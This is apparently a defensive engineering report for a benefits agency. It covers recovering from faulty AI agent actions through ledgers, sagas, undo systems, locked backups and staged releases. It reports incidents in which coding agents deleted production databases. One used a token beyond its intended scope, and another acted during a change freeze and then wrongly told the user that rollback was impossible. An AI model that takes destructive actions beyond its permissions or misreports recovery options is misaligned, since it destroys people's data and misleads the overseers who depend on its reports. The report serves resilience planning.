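| March 18 | The household sues, and the office's lawyers place a hold | Hidden, but the lawyers can read it |
| April 1 | The purge job finds the hold and skips the file | Past its schedule, and kept for the lawsuit |
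| October 4 | The lawsuit ends, the lawyers lift the hold, and the software sets a new purge date | Restorable for seven more days |
| October 11 | The job deletes the row and destroys its key | Gone, apart from any unencrypted copies |

The hold arrives fourteen days before the purge, but it works only if the job checks for holds when it deletes each file. If the job compiled its list at 22:00 and deleted the files at 02:00, it would miss a hold that a lawyer entered at 23:00. The new purge date in October leaves time to reinstate a hold that someone lifted by mistake. Without it, the job would delete the file the night the hold was lifted, because April 1 would already have passed. Only the lawyers should be able to lift a hold, and the hold must also cover backups that would otherwise expire.

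The office keeps the file for 193 days after the original purge date. To extend retention by more than a year for a whole series of records, it would need written approval from the National Archives, unless a court had ordered it to keep them or it had already asked to change the schedule. If the office had destroyed the key on March 2, the lawyers would have found the file unreadable sixteen days later, and the office would probably have had to report an unlawful destruction because the retention period had not ended.

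## Correcting benefit and payment records without erasing history

An agent that handles cases will usually change records rather than delete them, but a change can also destroy information. When software replaces the status "active" with "closed", an ordinary database keeps only the new value. Soft deletion doesn't preserve the old value, because it only covers deleted records.

Event sourcing preserves a record's history by storing every change as a permanent entry and computing the current state from those entries. Bookkeepers have long corrected errors this way, leaving the wrong entry in the books and adding another that cancels it.

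### One household's ledger

The table follows one household of the example agency. Its case was roughly the 800th that the agent closed after going wrong at 18:00.

| No. | Recorded | True from | Entry | Record after the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 20, 10:05 | January 20 | The household applies from Elm Street | Pending, Elm Street |
| 2 | February 3, 14:30 | February 1 | A worker awards $300 a month | Active, $300, Elm Street |
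| 3 | May 26, 18:40 | June 1 | The agent closes the case | Closed from June 1, Elm Street |
| 4 | May 27, 08:15 | May 23 | The household reports a move to Oak Road | Closed from June 1, Oak Road |
| 5 | May 27, 10:20 | June 1 | A worker cancels entry 3 | Active, $300, Oak Road |

A snapshot from 18:00 contains only the first two entries. If the office loaded it the next morning, the case would be active again, but the address would revert to Elm Street and the office would have no record of the move. Entry 5 reverses only what entry 3 changed, so when the software replays all five entries, it produces an active case at the new address, in time for the noon payment file.

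Entry 3 stays in the ledger because it had effects. A worker who took the household's call at 08:15 saw a closed case, and a closure letter may be on its way. Without the entry, the office couldn't explain either. Kansas already corrects some payment records in much the same way, leaving an excess collection on its books beside the refund.

The ledger also makes the mass repair faster. A program can find every closure recorded under the agent's login after 18:00, recalculate eligibility under the correct rule, and write a cancelling entry for each eligible household. Workers would then check only the doubtful cases, instead of spending 1,500 hours on all 18,000. This works only if nobody has tampered with the entries, so the agent's login should be able to add entries but not edit or remove them.

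### Two dates for every entry

Entry 4 has two dates because the household moved on May 23 and the agency found out four days later. Database designers call the date a fact became true its valid time, and the date the system recorded the fact its transaction time. A database that keeps both is bitemporal.

An agency can use both dates to recompute past entitlement. Suppose the household proves on June 16 that its working hours fell on April 1, which lowered its income and entitled it to $340 a month from then on. The office adds an entry recorded on June 16 and true from April 1. The software calculates a new total of $1,020 for April, May and June and reports that the $900 the office paid was $120 short. The program's rules about late reports determine whether the office owes that money.

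An auditor may instead want to know whether the worker made a mistake in April. The software can check this by ignoring everything recorded after April 30. The result is $300, so the payment was right given the information the office had then. If the office had overwritten the old income, the April payment would look like an error.

Recomputing April's benefits also requires the rates and eligibility rules that applied in April, so the office has to keep old versions of both. If an agent's model classified a deposit as wages, the ledger should store that classification so that it can be reused when recomputing, because the model might classify the deposit differently the second time.

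### When exact restoration erases later work

The lost address is an invented example, but when Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole saved file after a later edit, they erased the later work every time. They tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four text files in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. The first method restored the whole saved copy, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

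| Situation | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |
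| No copy could be saved first | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 |

In their tests of Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, an undo command removed the wrong change. An agent saved a version, and then a contributor saved another. The command stepped back one version, which would have undone the agent's change only if the agent had saved last. Instead, it removed the contributor's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

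The agent created a table in SQLite, a small database, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have shown a complete recovery.

A conditional correction worked better. Waghmare and Sufi saved a row's old value and wrote an update that would restore it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The update repaired the row even when someone had since edited a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the update left the newer value in place.

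An entry that cancels another needs the same condition. If the household had asked at 09:00 to close its case because it was leaving the state, a program that cancelled entry 3 without checking later entries might reopen a case the household wanted closed. The program should cancel a closure only if no later entry concerns the case's status, and send other closures to a worker. Waghmare and Sufi always let one writer finish before the next began, so their results don't cover a caseworker who saves a change while the repair is running.

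### Undoing a process with several steps

Closing a case takes several steps, often in different systems. A database can treat a group of changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a long transaction holds parts of the database and delays shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed the saga to avoid this. A saga is a series of short steps, and other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating steps amend the part that ran.

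Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ* and their compensating steps as *C₁*, *C₂*, …, *Cₙ*. If step *Tⱼ* fails, the software runs *Cⱼ₋₁*, and so on back to *C₁*. A closure at the example agency might have four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End the family's child care plan | Reopen the plan |
| 2 | Close the case | Reopen the case |
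| 3 | Put a closure letter in the print queue | Remove the letter from the queue |
| 4 | Take the household off the payment file | Put the household back |

If step 4 fails because the payment system is down, the software removes the letter, reopens the case and then reopens the plan. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps build on earlier ones. For example, if the agency allows a care plan only in an open case, the software has to reopen the case before the plan.

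A compensating step can fail too. The software then has to retry it, which is dangerous if the first attempt worked and only the confirmation was lost. A post on the blog tianpan.co describes a refund that times out and charges the card a second time when retried. Systems usually prevent this by giving each compensating step a unique number and ignoring repeats. The post also advises registering the compensating step before the forward step runs, because a crash between the two would otherwise leave a completed change with no record of how to undo it.

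The software must also save its progress so that it can resume after a crash. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude that sagas aren't correct without this property, known as durable execution. They built a prototype that could either compensate, as sagas do, or physically back out a whole workflow, and tested both on an online shopping workload. Backing out performed better when few processes competed for the same data, while sagas handled more work when many did or when steps took a long time. Benefit closures that wait overnight for a batch are closer to the conditions that favor sagas. If a compensation still fails after several attempts, the office needs to freeze the case and give it to a worker.

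A harder problem arises when another process uses an intermediate result. Each step of a saga becomes visible as soon as it finishes. If an overnight batch sees the closed case and recalculates the household's other benefits, reopening the case won't correct them. Chang and Geng propose a dependency graph, which records which operations relied on which others and under what conditions. After a failure, the software follows the links to find everything it needs to compensate. An office could build one by having each batch record the number of the entry that triggered it. The graph still wouldn't capture cases where a worker read "closed" on the screen and told the family to apply again. Marking new closures as provisional until the next morning and having the batches skip them would prevent much of this.

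Sagas also run their compensating steps only when a step fails, and all 18,000 wrong closures would have succeeded. The office therefore needs a way to run those compensating steps hours after a saga has finished. Tests of agents also tend to miss mistakes that don't cause a step to fail. *UndoBench* (2026), for example, uses 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight business domains to test whether an agent can recover when an outside system fails partway through a task. An agent could do well on it and still misread a rule and complete every step based on that misreading.

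### Rewind, repair, replay

In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Brown and Patterson described a way to restore a system to an earlier state without losing later work, and built it for an e-mail server. The operator rewinds the system to a point before the fault, repairs the fault, and has the software replay what users have done since. After a virus infection, for example, the operator could rewind to the day before, install a filter and replay the mail, and users would keep their legitimate messages.

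The example agency could rewind to 18:00, correct the income rule and replay the night. The new address would survive, because the software would replay the household's report too. It would decide the closed cases again under the corrected rule rather than repeat the agent's closures. The overnight batches would also run again on correct data, which would repair effects that a cancelling entry leaves behind.

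However, replaying a whole night takes longer than adding a cancelling entry, and the office has until 11:00. Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. If a worker told the family at 09:00 to apply again, replaying that application against a case that is now open could create a duplicate. Cancelling entries suit mistakes that are separate and easy to list, while replay is better when one wrong value has spread through many calculations.

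Either way, the office shouldn't go back further than it has to. Zhai and colleagues tested a rule for agents whose users change a request partway through a task. Under the rule, the agent returns only to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

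### Two agent systems with undo

SagaLLM is Chang and Geng's attempt to add sagas to groups of AI agents. Outside the models, it stores the data, a log of each operation with the agent's reasoning and the compensating action, and the dependency graph. Separate agents check the work before it takes effect. They see only a small amount of text, because models tend to lose track of earlier constraints in long conversations.

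In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems, two of which changed partway through. In one of those two, friends were driving to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver setting off for the airport at 13:00, even though that driver had arrived there at 12:40. A benefits agent that made the same mistake might plan a repair as if letters already in the mail were still in the print queue. A permanent log of completed actions guards against this mistake.

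The evidence for SagaLLM itself is thin. Chang and Geng report no success rates and compare the systems mainly through example schedules. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet their table shows a plan from OpenAI's o1 that gets everyone to the wedding on time. The tests used scheduling problems rather than real bookings. In their travel design, a traveler who cancels a flight still pays any fee the airline charges, so cancelling doesn't restore the traveler's original position.

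Kang and colleagues later tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation registry as a safety check on customer service agents. Average scores rose for four of six models on airline tasks but fell for five of six on retail tasks.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services, and they credit Brown and Patterson for the idea of its undo operator. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of at most 20 commands. Before each attempt, the system notes the current state and its severity:

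*severity* = *w₁* × alerts + *w₂* × broken service guarantees + *w₃* × lost capacity

The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are positive numbers. If severity is no higher after the attempt, the repair stands. Otherwise, a fourth agent undoes the repair's actions from a stack, latest first. In one illustration, a faulty repair raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The system refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

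Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on one benchmark and 9 of 18 on another. On the first benchmark, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

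Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. This is good evidence for undo, although 13 problems is a small sample. The results on the second benchmark are less convincing. In eight of its problems, STRATUS exploited the fact that restarting the affected component removed the artificial fault, and Chen and colleagues admit that a restart may not fix real faults.

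STRATUS's undo doesn't fully cover data inside applications or interactions with outside parties, both of which are common in a benefits office. It also relies on only one agent changing the system at a time, whereas caseworkers and clients change benefit records all day. Its severity measure would have rated all 18,000 closures acceptable, because closing an eligible family's case triggers no alert and takes no server offline. An office would have to add its own warning signs, such as an unusual number of closures per hour.

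Evidence from working systems is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found only one study with production evidence for applications built on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work, and have no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent. An agency buying such a system should ask for a timed recovery on the agency's own test data, including later changes made by other people.

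### What a permanent history costs

Storage is probably the smallest problem. If each of the example agency's 400,000 households generated 50 entries a year at two kilobytes each, the ledger would grow by 40 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. An agent's prompts and reasoning could take up far more space. Recomputing every case from its first entry would be slow, so the software needs to save the computed state periodically and start from the latest saved version.

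Changes in record format cause more trouble. An income entry might hold a monthly figure this year and weekly figures three years from now, after a change in the law. The office can't rewrite the old entries, so its software must read every format it has used. If a developer drops support for an old format, the office can no longer recompute entitlement for the years recorded in it.

A permanent history also preserves mistakes about people. If an agent wrongly flags a household for fraud, the flag stays in the ledger after a worker cancels it, and another agent that reads the full history might treat it as evidence. The office can hide cancelled entries from agents and caseworkers and show them only to auditors. It must still delete records from the ledger when the law requires it. Removing one entry from the middle can change every state computed after it, so deleting a household's whole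 file is safer.

Staff have to change their habits as well. Database administrators are used to fixing urgent problems by editing values directly, but in an event-sourced system the next replay would wipe out such a fix because no entry records it. Developers, auditors and caseworkers need to understand why an entry has two dates, and contractors who know only the old system will need training. An office can limit the disruption by starting with the fields where mistakes do the most harm, such as case status, income, benefit amount and address.

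Finally, a replay can repeat effects outside the system. If the letter program responds to every closure entry it reads, replaying the night of May 26 could print up to 18,000 closure letters a second time. The office should switch that program off during a replay, and the program should keep its own list of entries it has already acted on. *Always-On Agents* describes a similar fault in which an agent that restarts from a saved state may repeat an action or regain a permission that should have expired. The office should therefore check its agent's permissions against the current list before restarting it, instead of loading the permissions the agent had at 18:00.

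## Backups that an administrator or agent cannot delete

A permanent ledger protects a record only while the database that holds it survives. An administrator can usually delete the whole database, and often the backups too. So can an AI agent that has or finds an administrator's login. An office therefore needs at least one immutable backup, a copy that nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete before a set date.

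### How a retention lock works

Cloud services store each backup as an object, which is a file with information attached. In write-once storage, that information includes a retention date. If the example agency saves a copy on May 26 and locks it for 90 days, the storage service rejects any command to delete or overwrite that copy until August 24. If a program saves another file under the same name, the service keeps both versions.

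Amazon's storage service can lock backups in two modes. In "governance mode", an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early. In "compliance mode", nobody can lift or shorten the lock, including the account owner, though the owner can extend it. Only compliance mode makes a backup immutable, because an agent with an administrator's login could lift a governance lock. Governance mode prevents accidents by ordinary users and suits a trial period, when staff may need to correct a wrong end date for a lock.

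Closing an Amazon account eventually deletes even the objects under the stronger lock, so the office should also keep a copy in a separate account with different administrators, preferably at another company. That account should fetch the data from the live system, so that the live system holds no password an agent could use to reach the backups. The encryption keys need the same separation, because destroying a backup's key makes the backup unreadable.

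No command can change or delete a copy kept offline on a tape or a disconnected disk. An offline copy is usually older than the online copies, and someone has to fetch it. It can also burn, so it should be kept in another building.

### Why replication is not a backup

Replication keeps a second live copy of a database and copies every change to it within seconds. If the first machine breaks, the second can take over almost at once. But replication also copies deletions, so a record deleted from the first machine is deleted from the second too.

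Copies in several regions can disappear together too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Replication between regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. On May 20, 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, which hosted PocketOS, and took it offline.

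### Ninety-six databases at one contractor

The largest recent loss of US government databases involved people with inside access. *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, a Justice Department press release from May 2026, reports that a contractor serving more than 45 federal agencies fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours. Prosecutors alleged that about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, according to the department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*.

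Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026. In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

The agencies' losses varied. In a letter to the General Services Administration (GSA), the National Archives (NARA, 2025) wrote that the contractor, Opexus, had restored GSA's databases to their latest backup, from February 14. GSA permanently lost everything it had entered since then, including requests and letters from February 18, as well as the audit logs. Those four days included a holiday weekend, which probably kept the loss small. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*, citing Bloomberg,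 reports that another agency lost a month of request records, from February 18 to March 18.

Other agencies rebuilt data that the backup lacked. The Export-Import Bank lost tracking data on 12 information requests and used its own internal systems to fill the gaps left by Opexus's recovery (NARA, 2025). The Merit Systems Protection Board lost four requests, which its analysts recreated from their own knowledge and other records (Fischer, 2025). According to the same letter, the National Archives told all agencies about the outage on June 5, fifteen weeks after the deletion. In another letter, Fischer (2025) reports that the Internal Revenue Service found no losses.

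Staff can rebuild four requests from memory, but they cannot rebuild 400,000 benefit cases that way. An agency whose contractor hosts its data should keep its own locked copy. It should also send the audit logs to locked storage every few minutes, because whoever deletes a database has a reason to delete the logs too.

### Backups that nobody knew about

Reports conflict over whether the backups of the deleted PocketOS database survived, because the company's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. The deletion, on Friday, April 24, 2026, took nine seconds. The agent used a token that Crane had created only for managing web domains. Railway, which hosted the database, stored its backups in the same volume (a virtual disk), so the command deleted both. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to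 collect rental cars, but the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had another copy of the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Before the restoration, Crane had spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether a copy existed.

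Railway's other customers couldn't count on the same help. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer who lost data on April 13 asked for any snapshot, and Railway offered none. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer called docrocket-mad, who had destroyed tables with a command inside the database, was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not a command of that kind. An agency should ask its host in writing which deletions its backups cover and how quickly it will restore them.

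An agent can also give wrong advice about recovery. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive told users the company had backups and a one-click restore. A spokesperson later told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the answer and that Replit now has it search the documentation. A user who believed the agent might have missed the recovery window. Staff need recovery instructions they can open without the agent, and they should try them whatever the agent reports.

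### The fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while a worker was moving batteries to the basement to separate them from the servers. All 709 government systems in the building stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report from the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The center had 693 of them running again by November 14. The government moved the other 16 to a center in Daegu, and the last came back on December 30, 95 days after the fire.

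The fire destroyed 96 systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work files. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost everything they had saved there, and that the storage was too large and slow for an external backup. A line carrying ten gigabits a second could have copied the files in about eight days, and later backups would have needed to copy only the changes. If the disks were too slow for that, the office could have bought faster ones or stopped accepting files it couldn't back up.

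State auditors put the total damage from the fire at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, nearly six times the center's own estimate (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). The government now wants its most important systems to recover within an hour of a disaster (최, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, 2026) and plans to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 (한, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, 2026).

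### Nightly, hourly and continuous copies

Suppose the example agency's agent deletes the whole case database at 17:00. The office has recorded 6,000 changes since midnight, 300 of them since 16:30, and re-entering a change takes two minutes. Under every schedule, the office makes a full copy at midnight, which takes four hours to load. Hourly copying adds a small file of changes at half past each hour, and each file takes two minutes to load. Continuous copying saves every change within seconds, and the software can replay the changes 20 times faster than they happened.

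| Schedule | Recovery point | Database back at | Changes lost | Work to re-enter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | Midnight | 21:00 | 6,000 | 200 hours |
| Hourly | 16:30 | 21:34 | 300 | 10 hours |
| Continuous | Seconds before 17:00 | 21:51 | A few at most | Minutes |

Copying more often slows the restore slightly here, because there are more changes to load, but it saves up to 200 hours of typing.

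Copying more often helps much less when nobody notices the damage for hours, as with the 18,000 wrong closures. When staff found them at 09:00, the last clean nightly copy was 33 hours old and the last clean hourly copy was 15.5 hours old. Continuous copying could recreate the database as it stood at 18:00 the previous evening, just before the first closure.

To keep the night's legitimate work, the office should load the clean copy beside the live database, not over it, and use it to find and correct the wrong closures. But under continuous copying, a restore that started at 09:00 would finish at 13:54, too late for the office to finish its corrections by the 11:00 deadline. A delayed replica, which is a live second copy that applies every change 24 hours late, would solve this. At 09:00 it would show the database as it was at 09:00 the day before. Replaying the next nine hours of changes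 would take 27 minutes, so by 09:27 a program could start comparing each case's status before and after the fault. An administrator can still delete a delayed replica, so the office would need the locked copy as well.

### Testing a restore

Offices often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it. An FBI analyst accidentally deleted 307 administrative records from a system for information requests, and NARA wrote that the bureau could not restore them from backup or other sources. MeriTalk reported that auditors found staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had documented and tested contingency plans inconsistently.

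Once a month, the example agency could load a randomly chosen backup and compare 300 random cases, including their payments and letters, with the ledger. If all 300 match, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the cases in that backup are damaged. Damage could still affect almost 4,000 households, so the agency should also check some cases of every type, including the oldest. Monthly tests work well with a 90-day lock because, if the backup program breaks the day after a test, the agency will find out at the next one, while about 60 days of good copies remain.

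Every quarter, and after any change to the database's format, someone who didn't build the backup system should restore everything on an isolated machine that can't send letters or payments, using only the written instructions. The restore should be timed until a caseworker can open a case and the office can build a payment file, because a database that loads but doesn't support that work is of little use. The office should also try to delete a locked test copy with the administrator's login and with the agent's, and both attempts should fail.

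To recover from slow corruption, staff search the old copies for the last correct one. They pick a case they know is wrong and check it in the middle copy of the 90 nightly backups. If the case is already wrong there, they try an earlier copy, and if it is right, a later one. They halve the range each time, so they find the last correct copy in about seven tries. Each copy takes four hours to load, so the search takes about 28 hours of loading, compared with up to 360 hours for checking every copy.

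When a fault damages 400 cases a night, the cases go wrong on different dates. A random sample of 300 cases from the first night's copy would have only about a one in four chance of including a damaged one, so that copy could easily pass as clean. Staff should trace several wrong cases back through the copies and repair each case from the last copy in which it was correct. If copies are locked for only 90 days and nobody notices the fault for four months, every remaining copy may contain damage. The office could guard against this by locking one copy a month for a year.

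### Cost, locked-in mistakes and personal data

If the agency's database fills two terabytes, 90 full copies take up 180 terabytes and would cost $3,600 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte, in an office that pays out $120 million. Saving only the changes between weekly full copies would cost much less. Staff time for the restore tests may well cost the agency more than the storage. At the same storage price, one copy of G-Drive would have cost about $17,000 a month.

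If nobody can remove a lock, nobody can undo a mistake made when setting it. If someone types 2126 instead of 2026 as the retention date, the office could be paying to store that copy for a century. Staff can prevent this by setting a maximum retention period and by trying new settings under the weaker lock first. An agent should not be able to set locks, since a faulty agent could fill the account with files that nobody can delete.

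Personal data is a harder case because nobody can delete one household's records from a locked backup. If the law requires the office to erase a file, the office can let the backups expire, which may take longer than the law allows, or it can encrypt each household's records with a separate key from the start and destroy that key when needed. But anyone who can destroy all the keys can make every backup unreadable, even if it is locked. Destroying more than a few keys at once should therefore require two people's approval.

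Restoring an old backup also brings back files that the office erased after the backup was made, unless their encryption keys have been destroyed. The office needs a list of those erasures, by case number rather than name, and must repeat them before anyone uses the restored database. The list has to be stored apart from the database, or a restore would replace it with an older version.

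## Releasing changes in stages and rolling them back

Restoring a database from backup takes hours, so it is better to catch a faulty change while it affects only a few cases. Software companies do this by releasing changes in stages and returning to the old version if something goes wrong. A benefits office can do the same with new code, new eligibility rules and new versions of its AI agent, including changes to its model, instructions or permissions.

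The basic tool is a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off while the program runs. The office installs the new code with the flag off, then turns the flag on for a few people. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Feature toggles*, the department's developers can turn on a feature for everyone, a percentage of users or a named list without reinstalling the website.

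Programs also need a default for when they can't read the flag. *Use Flipt feature flags*, from the documentation for the US military moving system MilMove, includes sample code that lets users in if the flag check fails, because another service has already confirmed who they are. If the flag controls whether an agent may close cases, the default should be off.

### From a parallel run to full release

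Suppose the example agency has a new version of its income program that fixes an old bug. The office could release it in four stages.

| Stage | Households affected | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | None, though the software compares all 400,000 cases | Workers can trace every difference they check to the bug fix | Correct the new version and run it again |
| Canary release | 1,000, for one monthly payment cycle | Workers check all 1,000 and find no error that the change caused | Turn off the flag and repair the cases |
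| Wider release | 40,000, for another cycle | Errors and complaints exceed those of other households by no more than a margin set beforehand | Turn off the flag and repair the cases |
| Full release | All 400,000 | Checks and appeals reveal no new fault before the appeal period ends | Return to the old version and repair the cases |

The U.S. Digital Service's *Core principles of product launches in government* advises agencies to choose their measures and targets before the first stage of a release. A team that sets them afterwards, with a deadline close, may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The *Release Management Plan* from WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, tells project teams to document their rollback procedures.

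In a parallel run, both versions decide the same real cases, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Suppose a bug fix should change 8,000 decisions, and a new fault wrongly changes another 2,000, or 0.5 percent of the caseload. The software will list 10,000 differences, a fifth of them wrong. A worker who checks 20 of these at random has about a 1 percent chance of missing the fault.

Comparing two versions of an agent is harder, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The office should first run the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ on 1 percent of cases, the office can expect thousands of differences that the change did not cause.

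A parallel run can't reveal a mistake that both versions make. It also works poorly when one step depends on the last. For example, an agent that "closes" a case in the trial will then find it still open, unless the office gives it a simulated copy. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns of a similar problem in systems that hold data, because the two versions can influence each other through whatever they share. The office therefore still needs a canary release, which applies the change to a small share of real cases and compares them with the rest.

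### How large a canary has to be

If a change wrongly decides 0.5 percent of cases, each case has a 99.5 percent chance of being decided correctly. If the cases are independent, the chance that a canary of *n* cases contains no error is therefore 0.995ⁿ. The last column below assumes that workers detect only half of the errors.

| Cases in the canary | Expected errors | Chance of seeing none if workers detect every error | Chance of seeing none if they detect half |
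|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 600 | 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 8% |

A canary of 200 would miss the fault more than a third of the time, and the full release would then give 2,000 households a wrong decision. If a canary of 1,000 showed no errors, the office could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean wrong decisions for almost 1,200 households. For this reason, Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary as a screen for severe faults and leaves subtler ones to later, larger stages.

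The independence assumption fails if the office takes all its canary cases from one place. If the fault affects only seasonal farm workers, even a large canary from a city office might contain none of them. Drawing cases at random from the whole caseload avoids this.

Existing errors can also hide new ones. If the old version gets 5 percent of cases wrong, the office would expect about 50 errors in a canary of 1,000 cases. A change that adds 5 more would be hard to detect, because chance alone often produces a bigger difference. Workers should compare each wrong decision with what the old version would have decided, so that they count only errors the change caused.

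### Signals that arrive late

Spotify describes canaries that last between a few hours and a day, which is long enough to notice that an app is crashing. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to process one unit of work. In a benefits office, that means a longer canary, which has to cover the overnight batches, the letters and the next monthly payment.

Google also warns against comparing results before and after a change, because other things change over time too. Closures might jump at the end of the month because a scheduled script closes overdue cases. Comparing canary households with other households over the same days avoids this mistake.

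Appeals are slower still. If households have 90 days to appeal, a one-week canary will produce almost no appeals even if the new version is bad. Even after the full 90 days, a canary of 1,000 may produce none. It would contain about five wrong decisions, and if only one wronged household in five appeals, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will. The office should have workers check the decisions directly, treat appeals as a late warning, and keep the old version ready until the appeal period ends.

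### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a trading firm installed new code in stages but didn't check each stage. From July 27, 2012, Knight put the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and the firm didn't require a second person to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once turned on an old trading function, and the missed server still had that function.

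On August 1, orders carrying the flag triggered the old function. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight didn't act on them, according to the SEC (2013). The trading program that needed the new code began only on August 1, so installing the code earlier on some servers had tested very little and was not a canary release.

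According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the security company released new versions of its program first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to other customers. Its configuration files, which specified the behavior the program looked for, skipped these stages. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows machines. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed.

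The faulty file made the program look for a 21st value when it had only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the last value. Four earlier files had worked, which increased the company's trust in the next one. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a canary group and then to wider groups, waiting after each step.

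An agent's instructions and an office's eligibility rules are also configuration. Editing a few words in either can affect thousands of decisions, even with no new code. The office should release these edits in the same stages as code.

### Why reverting code does not revert data

Knight's attempt to roll back made its losses worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which Knight had given a new meaning in the new code. In the old code, the flag still triggered the old function, which then ran on those servers too.

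*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article from Amazon Web Services, gives a simpler example. A new version of a program starts compressing the data it saves. If the office goes back to the old version, it can't read the data the new version saved. Even when the old version can read everything, returning to it doesn't correct past decisions. Reinstalling the previous day's version of the agent at 09:00 would have stopped further closures at the example agency, but the 18,000 closed cases would have stayed closed.

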